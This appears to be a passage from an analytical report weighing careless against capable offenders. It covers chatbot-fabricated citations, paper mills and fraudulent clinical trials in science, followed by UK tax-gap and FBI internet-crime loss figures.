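About 360 of the 4,046 references in Topaz's count may be real, because the software was right 91% of the time when it called a reference fabricated. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. The team had validated its method on 500 records, but Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the published letter lacked "considerable details" about the method. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University called the analysis "simplistic" because it counts a passing reference the same as one the findings depend on. The rise is more trustworthy than the level,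 since the team measured every year the same way, but some of the rise may come from changes in which journals the archive indexes.

### A few bad apples?

If a few people were flooding the literature with generated papers, one might expect most fabricated references to be in papers with few real ones. Yin and colleagues tested this "few bad apples" idea by grouping papers by the share of their references that had no match, then checking which groups had grown. The table gives the growth of the mildest and worst groups, in percentage points of all papers.

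| Collection | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +3.62 | +0.10 |
| bioRxiv | +1.46 | +0.17 |
| SSRN | +7.37 | +2.02 |
| PubMed Central | +1.43 | +0.02 |

The idea failed in all four collections, though by a much smaller margin on SSRN than in PubMed Central. Authors probably ask a model for references, get a mix of real and invented ones, and keep some without checking them. Topaz's figures fit that explanation, since 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

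The result is less clear for references than for papers. The other 246 papers in Topaz's audit, 9% of those affected, had at least three fabricated references each and must have contained between 18% and 37% of the fabricated references. On SSRN, the worst papers may account for more unmatched references than the mildest. A paper with 30 references would have at least 15 unmatched in the worst group and at most three in the mildest, which more than makes up for the worst group having fewer papers.

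A bigger limitation is that the test classifies papers rather than people. One paper mill could publish 100 papers with a single fabricated reference in each, and every one would count as mildly affected. Topaz's team found a small example that looked like mill work. The same two authors were at the centre of 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025, which contained 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. Yin and colleagues can therefore rule out a few heavily affected papers as the main source of fabricated references, at least outside SSRN, but not a few prolific offenders.

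Their findings suggest that affected papers tend to come from less experienced authors. For each affected paper, they checked how much the last-named author, who is often the most senior, had published by the end of 2022, and compared that with similar papers from the same field and date. The last authors on affected papers had published 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates than large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list before submission.

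By 2025 these authors had caught up with the other group. Their output had grown relative to that group's by a factor of 1.3 in PubMed Central, about two on arXiv and bioRxiv, and 3.1 on SSRN. Yin and colleagues suggest that AI lets inexperienced or sloppy researchers publish much more, so the people most likely to add fabricated references are now also productive. Some of the growth may be ordinary career progress, because people with few papers in 2022 were often just starting out, and the main comparison matched papers only by date and field. A paper mill's customer would also appear in these data as an unknown author with a sudden run of publications.

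### What gets past the checks

Moderators at arXiv screen manuscripts before posting them, with help from automated tools. Yin and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. In August 2025, 2.2% of the citations in the rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the share in accepted ones. The moderators were not checking reference lists, so they were probably reacting to other faults in the same papers. Even so, 78.8% of the fabricated citations passed moderation.

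Peer review removed few of the remaining fabricated references. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. This figure covers only preprints that journals published, and some reviewers and editors may have rejected worse ones.

A journal's prestige gives readers only limited protection. In Yin and colleagues' data, the rate was markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, but in between it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern. Publishers may differ more. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the problem is disproportionately common at large open-access publishers, and one publisher had more than 14 times the rate of the most selective journals. He would not name it because the raw rates don't adjust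 for the number and type of papers each publisher has in PubMed.

Publishers rarely act on fabricated citations after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that 98.4% of the affected papers had received no publisher action by the time of the audit. Google Scholar also creates entries for nonexistent works it finds in reference lists, so an author who searches for a doubtful title may find it there. Yin and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so they would not have counted a fabrication that enough people had copied.

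A careless author therefore has a high chance of success, as the harm identity defines it, without needing a broker. The rest of the paper may be sound, which makes an editor less likely to look closely enough to notice the fabricated reference.

### Mistake, recklessness or misconduct?

Topaz attributes many of the cases to honest mistakes. He favors correcting a paper if its fabricated references were incidental and retracting it if they were central to the conclusions. In one paper in his audit, on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

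Bauchner and Rivara argue for retracting every affected paper, and their reasons apply whatever the author intended. They write that people who agree to be authors take responsibility for the whole paper, and that retractions might make other authors check more carefully. The policy would be simple to apply, but it would punish a co-author who never saw the chatbot as much as the one who used it, and it would withdraw sound results because of a faulty citation that the results don't depend on.

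Resnik and Hosseini used to believe that a fabricated reference was never research misconduct, but now think it sometimes is. US federal rules define fabrication as making up data or results, and a reference is usually neither. In a review article, however, the cited papers are the data. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review of a drug's side effects that finds a particular reaction in five of 100 articles, but those five do not exist. They would call this reckless fabrication if the author took the five from a chatbot without checking, because chatbots are known to invent references. They would treat most other fabricated references as poor scholarship that needs correcting.

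This could apply to many papers. Topaz's team found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other types. Resnik and Hosseini anticipate the objection that institutions would receive more allegations than they could handle, and reply that they are not asking anyone to audit old papers and bring charges.

The Office of Research Integrity's guidance also requires proof that the author knew of the risk, which is harder to establish. A surgeon writing a first review may not have known of it, and institutions have rarely found misconduct based on recklessness alone.

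Ignorance is a much less plausible excuse in computational linguistics, the field that studies language models. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three of the field's main conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with fabricated references, half of them from the most recent meeting. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the final check before publication at one of these conferences in 2026 found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers. Most of these researchers must have known that models invent references. Some may have trusted a co-author or a newer tool, but it seems generous to call many of these cases honest mistakes.

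Journals can act without first deciding whether an author committed misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not publishers, decide whether it occurred. An author found to be reckless would still belong in the careless group, because a reckless author has no worked-out plan to deceive. The dispute is mostly about how severely to treat careless people.

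Careless citation is also much older than chatbots. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis that found almost 17% of the statements medical papers attributed to their sources were inaccurate, about half of them with major errors. Hosseini thinks fabricated citations are a smaller problem than AI-generated citations that point to real papers but are inaccurate or biased, which nobody can yet count at scale.

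### Formulaic papers from open data

A paper can have real data and real references and still be nearly worthless. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects questionnaire answers and the results of laboratory tests and physical examinations from thousands of people, and anyone can download the data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes how a group could build a matrix of the survey's hundreds of variables and look for statistically significant correlations without starting from a hypothesis. With 100 possible causes and 20 diseases, there are 2,000 pairs to test. At the usual 5% cut-off, about 100 pairs would look significant even if none of the possible causes affected any of the diseases. Each of those could become a paper whose readers would not learn about the other tests.

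In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for NHANES papers that link a single factor to a single health condition where analyzing several factors would be more appropriate. The search found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026). Byrne and Stender (2025) note in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals.

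The practice extends beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets, and used each dataset's counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast later years. Nine datasets appeared in far more papers in 2025 than forecast. Together they accounted for 23,005 papers that year, 11,577 more than forecast and three times the 2022 total.

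A forecast based on nine years of data is rough, and some of the growth may be legitimate, because datasets such as UK Biobank have added new material. The titles are more suspicious. Among papers using CDC WONDER, an American public health database, the share with the word "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years, and most of the papers followed the same steps in the same software. The number of papers on that database whose last author worked in Pakistan rose from one to 553.

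Spick and colleagues see signs of paper mills in all nine datasets, but they concede that outsiders can hardly distinguish a mill's output from the work of many individuals using language models separately. The surge reached NHANES in 2023, a database of drug side effects in 2024, and CDC WONDER in 2025. Either mills moving to new datasets or researchers copying a method that had worked for others could explain that sequence. The growth in papers using TriNetX, a collection of patient records and one of the nine datasets, came largely from the United States, where medical schools produced many of the papers for conferences. Tortured phrases don't help distinguish the cases, because papers of this kind seldom contain them.

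The author of a formulaic paper may believe the result, may suspect it is meaningless but need a publication, or may have bought the paper from a mill. The published article could look the same in each case. The excess papers from 2025 alone outnumber the papers Topaz's team flagged over three years by about four to one. If individuals wrote most of them, careless authors account for far more bad papers than the fabricated references suggest. If mills wrote most of them, a few businesses are responsible for much of what looks like widespread carelessness.

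## Which does more damage to science, once undetected fraud is considered?

Some bad papers change how doctors treat patients while others have no readers, so the people who write most of the bad papers may not do most of the damage. The clearest evidence on damage per paper comes from medicine. Researchers test treatments in randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment by chance. Others then pool the results of several trials in a meta-analysis, and committees use the pooled results to write guidelines for doctors. Investigators can therefore trace how a fabricated trial changed the pooled results and the guidelines.

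### Six authors and 290 trials

Retraction Watch lists the 30 researchers with the most retracted papers, whose totals range from 33 to 221. In *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues (2026) call these researchers *superretractors* and look for their names on 1,330 retracted trials. Six of them had co-authored 290 of the trials, or 22%. Most of these were by two anaesthetists, Yoshitaka Fujii in Japan (121) and Joachim Boldt in Germany (119). They worked independently on different topics, so together they had a part in about 18% of the 1,330 trials.

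Grieneisen and Zhang (2012), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, found that 15 people accounted for more than half of all retractions for alleged research misconduct. But alleged research misconduct was the reason for only a fifth of all retractions.

| | Trials with a superretractor | Other retracted trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 290 | 1,040 |
| Median year of publication | 2000 | 2020 |
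| Median time to retraction | 5,111 days | 482 days |
| Median citations | 21 | 5 |

On these figures, a superretractor's trial stayed in the literature for 14 years instead of 16 months and drew four times as many citations. But once Lyu and colleagues adjusted for the time before retraction, having a superretractor as an author was no longer a statistically significant predictor of more citations. They think these trials drew more citations mostly because they were in the literature for longer. If so, a careless trial that stayed there for 14 years might do as much harm.

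Time can't be the whole explanation, because citations rose with time for the other authors' trials but not for the superretractors'. Lyu and colleagues suggest that investigators went through nearly everything the superretractors had published, including minor trials that few people had cited.

The cutoff date also exaggerates the gap in retraction times. The list of trials ends in November 2024, so it includes trials from 2020 that journals retracted within about four years, but not any that will take 14 years to retract.

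### From a retracted trial to a guideline

The 1,330 trials come from VITALITY, a project that measured how retracted trials affected later research. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of these trials. The team reproduced 3,902 of the reviews' meta-analyses, then reran each one without the retracted trials. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4%, so a treatment that had looked better than the alternative now looked worse, or the reverse. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. The team judged that 68 of the reviews had substantially distorted results, and found 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews.

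One of the reviews pooled 19 trials to compare droperidol and granisetron, two drugs for nausea after surgery, and found a significant difference between them. When the team removed the retracted trials, only three remained and the difference disappeared. A later guideline cited the review but did not use that result, so a guideline on the list of 157 did not necessarily give bad advice.

The damage was concentrated in a minority of the trials, because only 312 of the 1,330 had entered any of these meta-analyses. The rest may have misled individual readers, but they did no harm through these meta-analyses.

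Removing trials retracted for data problems changed the direction of 8.5% of meta-analyses, while removing trials retracted for other reasons, such as plagiarism or a dispute over authorship, changed 8.0%. The difference may be slight partly because many meta-analyses are small. In the typical affected one, about a sixth of the trials were retracted, and removing that much evidence can change a result even if the evidence was sound. Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison, so their percentages measure how much the results depended on the retracted trials rather than how false those trials were.

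Smaller studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted publications made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which removing them changed more than half. It also describes a meta-analysis that found fewer deaths among Covid-19 patients who took ivermectin, a finding that disappeared when two publications were removed.

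Careless readers add to the damage that capable offenders do. Of the 847 reviews, 324 came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of the trials they used, which suggests that the reviewers had not checked. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected following a retraction. *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes work by Avenell and colleagues, who found one research group's discredited trials in 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials. They judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 13 guidelines and reviews, but by 2018 only one review had been reassessed and corrected.

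### An invented research network

Fabricated trials are an extreme case, since most bad papers are not trials. The Pharmakon Neuroscience Network gives some idea of how widely the more ordinary bad papers spread. In 2019, authors began listing it as their institution or thanking it for funding, but no such network of scientists existed. It was a scheme for selling authorship, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026).

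In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, McIntosh (2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications connected with such research. Policy documents cited 57 of them, clinical guidelines 12 and patents 480. McIntosh concludes that questionable research is as likely as other research to influence policy and clinical guidance. More than 90% of the 278 authors McIntosh traced kept publishing after the 2022 exposure.

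It isn't clear how many of the 2,000 papers are bad. Retraction Watch describes them as papers with at least one author who listed the network as an affiliation. But for *Beyond Retractions*, McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026) searched the full text of published work for the network's name and found only 140 items, of which they kept 120 for analysis. The larger set probably includes other work by the same authors, some of it perhaps sound. Patent citations are also weak evidence of harm, because patents list background reading that the invention may not depend on.

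The 120 papers are a more reliable sample of the scheme's output. They appeared in 56 journals from 12 publishers and had a median of 41 citations, nearly twice the figure for the superretractors' trials. One graduate student was an author on all of them. He resigned from his university after McIntosh and a colleague alerted it, but journals have retracted only three articles connected with the network.

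Citations don't measure all of the damage. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney, closed her laboratory in 2017 because paper mills had begun producing fake studies of the genes she had worked on for two decades, according to Live Science's *Fake studies are slowing lifesaving medical research*.

### What careless papers cost

A single fabricated reference usually does much less damage. In November 2025 the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article by a co-founder of Retraction Watch. *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the journal had not updated the paper a year after publication. A reader who doesn't look up a fake reference may believe an unsupported claim, but except in review articles, a paper's own findings seldom depend on such a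 reference.

One argument for taking careless work more seriously is its volume. If each of the roughly 147,000 fabricated references that Yin's team estimated for 2025 took up an hour of one person's time, the total would be about 80 years of full-time work. The hour is a guess, and most references never get a second look. But the people who do look are often reviewers and editors, whose time is already short. *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers* (2021) argues that the growing mental burden on reviewers weakens science's ability to filter out problematic papers. A reviewer who has spent the evening on a formulaic manuscript has less attention left for a forged one, so careless authors may make it easier for capable offenders to succeed.

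Damage to trust is harder to measure. *Below the Surface* (2026) lists both publicised cases of false research and the spread of high-volume, low-quality work among the things that weaken science's standing. A famous fraud probably damages public trust more than any number of faulty reference lists. Faulty reference lists may do more to damage trust among researchers, who can avoid Fujii's papers but still have to use reference lists.

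Carelessness can also ruin an important study. John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist and journal editor, developed a statistical test that compares patients' ages, weights and other characteristics at the start of a trial, to see whether chance could plausibly have produced the groups. The test helped to expose Fujii in 2012. Carlisle (2020) recalls in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* that all the false data he had previously detected came from deceit, except in one trial. The exception was PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted and replaced with a revised version. Xu and colleagues used PREDIMED to test their search method and counted 2,846 articles and reviews that cited it. It would take about 135 trials by superretractors to match that number.

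PREDIMED is unusual, and many of those citations may refer to conclusions that survived the revision. Still, it shows that the harm a paper does depends heavily on how much other people rely on it. A capable offender can choose a subject that will attract attention, while a careless error occurs in an influential study only by accident.

### How detection bias distorts the count

Investigators know about Fujii, Boldt and Pharmakon because somebody caught them, and offenders who are harder to catch may look quite different.

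Suppose a field publishes 1,000 bad papers, 600 by careless offenders and 400 by capable ones. If journals catch 50% of the careless offenders' papers and 5% of the capable offenders' papers, they catch 300 and 20 respectively. Capable offenders then account for about 6% of the caught papers but 40% of all the bad papers.

If we counted only the caught papers, a skilled paper would have to be 15 times as damaging as a careless one for the two groups to do equal harm. Including the undetected papers lowers that figure to 1.5 times.

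Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the true totals of 600 careless papers (300 ÷ 0.5) and 400 skilled ones (20 ÷ 0.05). But nobody knows the detection rate for skilled work, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table changes only that rate, keeping the 300 careless and 20 skilled papers that journals caught and the 50% detection rate for careless papers.

| Share of skilled papers caught | Skilled papers in total | Skilled share of all bad papers |
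|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 14% |
| 10% | 200 | 25% |
| 5% | 400 | 40% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 63% |

Authorship sales are a likely real example. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records from computer science. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) reports that computer-generated text was a reason for about a third of the retractions and direct authorship misconduct for less than 2%. Sokolov does not think sales are rare. People arrange them in private messages that leave no clear trace in the paper, and publishers usually cite only what they can prove. In an experiment, the Estonian science site Novaator secured a place on a paper in 20 days for 800 US dollars.

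Once an offender becomes notorious, detection bias works in the opposite direction, as it probably did for the flagged editors at *PLOS ONE*. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which 91% of the superretractors' papers that qualified for retraction had been retracted, a far higher share than one would expect for an ordinary fraud. The extra attention also spreads to co-authors. The investigation of Yoshihiro Sato, a Japanese bone researcher, led to his frequent co-author Jun Iwamoto, who is now a superretractor too.

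At that 91% rate, the six authors' 290 retracted trials imply about 319 that deserved retraction. If journals had caught only 10% of everyone else's, the 1,040 other retracted trials would represent 10,400 that deserved retraction. The six would then account for 3% of the total instead of the published 22%. The 10% is invented, but any plausible figure well below 91% would also make their share much smaller than 22%.

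So a few known offenders look too dominant because their work has been closely scrutinized, while poor detection hides many others. Those others can include careless authors. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references in Topaz's audit, but they had retracted 28.7% of the suspected mill papers in Richardson's collection. Counting retractions could therefore understate careless work, even though software easily finds invented references.

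### Asking for the spreadsheet

One way around the problem is to examine a set of papers before anyone has detected fraud in them. Carlisle, then an editor at *Anaesthesia*, did this with all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements. He looked for copied blocks of numbers, impossible values, wrong calculations and sequences unlikely to occur by chance. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have had to retract it.

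| | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet supplied | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| No spreadsheet | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The two rows are not directly comparable, because Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only for trials that had made him suspicious. From 2019, the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries that submitted many, including China, South Korea and Egypt. Carlisle's figures for that period include 108 spreadsheets from the seven countries, and about 44% of those had false data too. Suspicion about particular trials therefore doesn't explain the high rate, although the choice of countries might. Carlisle also wonders whether he looked harder at trials from China and Egypt.

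A safer figure is 8%, the 43 zombies as a share of all 526 submissions. Carlisle very likely missed some zombies among the trials without spreadsheets, so if his judgements were sound, the real share was higher. The figure covers submissions rather than published trials, but about a third of the trials with false data were later published, usually in a different journal.

Undetected fraud is not always skilled, because even crude fakes can stay hidden when nobody asks for the data. In one fake trial, all 32 reported rates had an even numerator. In another, its authors said that a medical student, whom the paper did not credit, had invented the data. Carlisle had read that paper through several revisions before he noticed the repeated numbers. A third trial went through five revisions and was published before the journal asked for its spreadsheet, which contained long copied sections and took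 Carlisle more than 24 hours to analyse. His older test of patients' starting characteristics would have missed most of the trials with false data.

Carlisle used "zombie" for trials in which he thought the authors had been lying or incompetent, so the term does not always mean fraud. He did not count the two separately. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* describes the 26% as "entirely fabricated", which goes further than he did. Copied blocks of patients are hard to explain innocently, but a wrong calculation could easily be an honest mistake. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that checks on published data can reveal a problem but only an investigation can establish the cause. It adds that the cause matters little to readers, who want to know whether they can rely on the paper. The cause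 does matter a good deal to anyone designing a safeguard.

Checks of published trials also find many suspect ones that journals have neither retracted nor flagged. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes a screening of 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews. A quarter merited exclusion, and removing them made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews. Lyu and colleagues cite a check of 95 trials in Cochrane reviews that raised some concerns about 24 and serious concerns about six. Journals had retracted or attached a warning to only two of those 30. The results depend on how strict the test is, and failing it does not prove fraud, but journals have clearly dealt with only a small part of the problem.

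### Screening 2.6 million cancer papers

Examining spreadsheets is practical for hundreds of trials but not for a whole literature. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to recognise the style of paper mills, which tend to reuse templates. The training data were the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as mill products and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The team then ran the model on 2,647,471 papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.87%). The annual share flagged grew from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s.

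A flag means only that the wording resembles a mill's. The true share depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of mill papers that the model flags, which was 87% in tests. Specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves alone, which was 96% in one test and 99% in another. They are related to the flagged share like this:

**flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)**

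If 9.87% of papers are flagged and the specificity is 96%, mills produced about 7% of the papers, and nearly four in ten flags would be false. If the specificity is 99%, mills produced about 10%, and one flag in eleven would be false. Scancar and colleagues' estimate falls between these, with about 30% of flags false, assuming that mills produced 10% of the papers.

The evidence for the model's specificity is weak, because the genuine papers used in the tests were not typical. Many came from four leading journals or from Nordic institutions, where mill papers are presumably rare. If the model wrongly flagged one in ten ordinary genuine papers, those errors alone would account for all the flags. The risk of false flags is greatest for papers from China, which received about two thirds of all flags. Most of the mill papers the model missed were Chinese, which the team takes as some reassurance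 that it doesn't simply penalise Chinese writing. But most of the known mill papers in the tests were Chinese, and the training set contained only 101 genuine papers from Chinese institutions, all from the four leading journals. A test on ordinary genuine papers from China would be more convincing.

An earlier estimate put mill papers at 3% of biology and medicine. Even at that rate, the cancer research collection would contain about 79,000 mill papers. Journals had retracted only 2,270 papers in the collection as mill products, which is about 3% of the 79,000 and about 1% of the larger totals that the screening implies. The 5% detection rate in the invented example may have been too high.

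These papers can be common without being influential. *Nature* reported in July 2026 that suspected mill papers on cancer attract significantly more citations than legitimate ones, according to Lacsina in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*. Some of those citations come from the mills themselves, which often cite their own papers, possibly because customers pay for the citations, as Scancar and colleagues note. A hundred mill papers that cite one another would look influential but might mislead nobody. Some real scientists, like the two in Detroit, do build on mill papers.

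### The likely mix

If 3% of biomedical papers come from mills, mill papers are about eight times as common as papers with fabricated references, which Topaz's team found at a rate of one in 277 in early 2026. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different years and the team's audit missed many fabrications. But even if the audit caught only one in five affected papers, mill papers would still be more common. The difference is probably greater in laboratory research on cancer, where the screening flagged a larger share of papers.

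Carelessness produces other errors besides fabricated references. The formulaic studies of open health data could come from either careless authors or paper mills. If every misquoted source or miscalculated average counted, careless authors would far outnumber everyone else, as they surely did before chatbots. Paper mills lead only among papers that contribute nothing a reader should rely on, and even there nobody knows the ratio for science as a whole.

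The evidence suggests that capable offenders do more damage. If mill papers are at least as common as papers with careless generated text, they probably do more harm overall, because a fabricated experiment usually misleads readers more than a missing reference does. That could be wrong if hardly anyone outside the mills uses their papers. It is also less certain for clinical trials, where a single mistake can affect patients and where many of Carlisle's zombie trials may be the work of incompetent authors. The journal *Anaesthesia* tried to find out whether they were, but had great difficulty persuading universities and other employers to investigate.

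## Where do the losses fall in tax evasion, scams and other fraud?

Unlike *Anaesthesia*, a tax authority has the power to inspect someone's books and ask why a figure is wrong. Every year HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which collects most UK taxes, estimates the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax that people and companies should have paid and what they did pay. The estimate for the 2024 to 2025 tax year was £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of all tax due, according to HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026). HMRC also divides the gap by behaviour, so the losses from carelessness and organised crime can be compared directly.

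| Behaviour | What it covers | Share of the gap | Amount (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable care | Careless records or returns | 35% | 20.7 |
| Error | Mistakes despite reasonable care | 16% | 9.5 |
| Evasion | Registered taxpayers hiding or misstating what they owe | 12% | 7.1 |
| Criminal attacks and the hidden economy | Organised fraud and smuggling; undeclared work and businesses | 14% | 8.3 |
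| Legal interpretation, non-payment and avoidance | Disputes about the law, unpaid debts, artificial schemes | 23% | 13.6 |

HMRC's announcement gives the first three shares. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, puts the combined share of evasion, criminal attacks and the hidden economy at 26%. Subtraction gives the last two rows. For the previous year, HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) put criminal attacks at 9%, the hidden economy at about 5%, legal interpretation and non-payment at 12% each, and avoidance at 1%.

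Carelessness cost more than the three kinds of deliberate crime combined, £20.7 billion against £15.4 billion. Much of the deliberate crime also takes little skill. A builder who takes cash for a job and leaves it off the tax return, for example, needs no expertise to evade tax. Organised crime accounts for less of the gap. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) also sorts the gap by type of taxpayer and attributes 8% of it, about £4.7 billion, to criminals, which is less than a quarter of the cost of carelessness. Some capable evaders must be in other groups, such as wealthy individuals, who account for 6%.

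Small businesses account for 62% of the tax gap. ICAEW reports that HMRC believes 55% of small companies may be submitting incorrect returns, and that 34% understate their tax by more than £1,000. The research group TaxWatch calculates in *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) that small businesses now fail to pay 45% of the corporation tax they owe, up from 24% in 2018 to 2019. The 55% and 34% are shares of companies rather than of unpaid tax, so a minority of determined evaders could still be responsible for much of the money.

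### How HMRC estimates what nobody paid

For several taxes, HMRC picks taxpayers at random, audits them, and scales the results up to everyone. Ordinary audits concentrate on people who look suspicious, so they can't show how common a problem is. Random ones can, much as Carlisle learned more once his journal asked for spreadsheets routinely. Auditors still miss things, so HMRC multiplies what they find:

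**estimated loss = average underpayment found × number of taxpayers × non-detection multiplier**

HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) gives a central multiplier of 1.376 for small companies' corporation tax, with a range from 1 to 1.859. If auditors found an average underpayment of £1,000 across two million companies, the loss found would be £2 billion, and applying the multipliers would give a central estimate of £2.75 billion and an upper estimate of £3.7 billion. For people who file their own returns on business income, the central multiplier is 1.908, so nearly half of the estimated loss is tax that auditors did not find.

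HMRC borrowed these multipliers from the US tax authority, which had calculated them by comparing audits from the late 1970s and early 1980s with independent records of people's income. The method could not show how much the auditors had missed where no such record existed, as with cash. HMRC planned to replace the American values with ones from panels of its own auditors, who would estimate the missing tax anonymously, see the group's average and revise their answers over three rounds.

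The multiplier corrects for detection bias, which matters here because concealment is one reason auditors miss tax. Unlike a careless company, a competent evader does not usually leave the evidence in its own files.

HMRC estimates how much VAT and duty on goods such as alcohol and tobacco goes unpaid by calculating how much tax consumers' total spending should have produced and subtracting what it received. The result includes losses from undetected offenders, but doesn't show who they were or whether they acted deliberately.

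HMRC calls the split by behaviour illustrative because it combines HMRC's own records with assumptions, expert judgement and projections from older data. Someone has to decide whether a missing invoice was forgotten or hidden. Penalties are lower for carelessness than for deliberate evasion, so evaders have good reason to seem disorganised, and some of the 35% attributed to carelessness is probably evasion. If just over an eighth of the loss attributed to carelessness were really deliberate, carelessness and deliberate crime would cost the same.

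HMRC's estimates of the tax gap have changed with revisions. HMRC first put carelessness at 31% of the gap for 2023 to 2024, and a year later ICAEW reported the figure for the same period as 35%. HMRC's estimate of the total gap for 2022 to 2023 began at 4.8% of tax due, rose to 5.7% and is now 6.6%. HMRC rates 35% of the latest gap as highly uncertain and a further 14% as very highly uncertain.

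The most skilled evasion may be the hardest to include in estimates of lost tax. In *Tax gap 2026*, written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, Lacey (2026) complains that HMRC refuses to release what it knows about tax lost on overseas income and assets. HMRC says it aims to publish a separate offshore estimate in 2027.

The tax gap also measures only what remains after enforcement. HMRC says it collected or protected a record £48 billion in 2024 to 2025 that would otherwise have gone unpaid. Lacey credits its specialist unit for big businesses with £16 billion, more than twice the roughly £7 billion of the tax gap that large businesses still account for. If auditors spend most of their effort on organised criminals and large companies, carelessness will cause most of the remaining loss, even if those groups would take far more without any checks. A small remaining loss from capable offenders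 may be a sign that the safeguards against them work.

### A million complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. Fraud made up 45% of the complaints but 85% of the losses, so the average loss per complaint was much higher for fraud than for other crimes.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses ($ million) | Average loss ($) |
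|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 216 | 1,127 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 122 | 1,374 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 8,649 | 118,500 |
| Tech or customer support fraud | 47,794 | 2,135 | 44,664 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 3,047 | 123,005 |

Phishing messages impersonate a company to obtain passwords or other personal details. In business email compromise, a criminal takes over or imitates an email account to divert a payment. Investment fraud was by far the costliest type, with 7% of complaints and 41% of losses, whereas phishing had 19% of complaints and 1% of losses. These figures can understate the losses from phishing, because the FBI gives each complaint only one type. A phishing email that led to a diverted payment may well be counted in the last row of the table.

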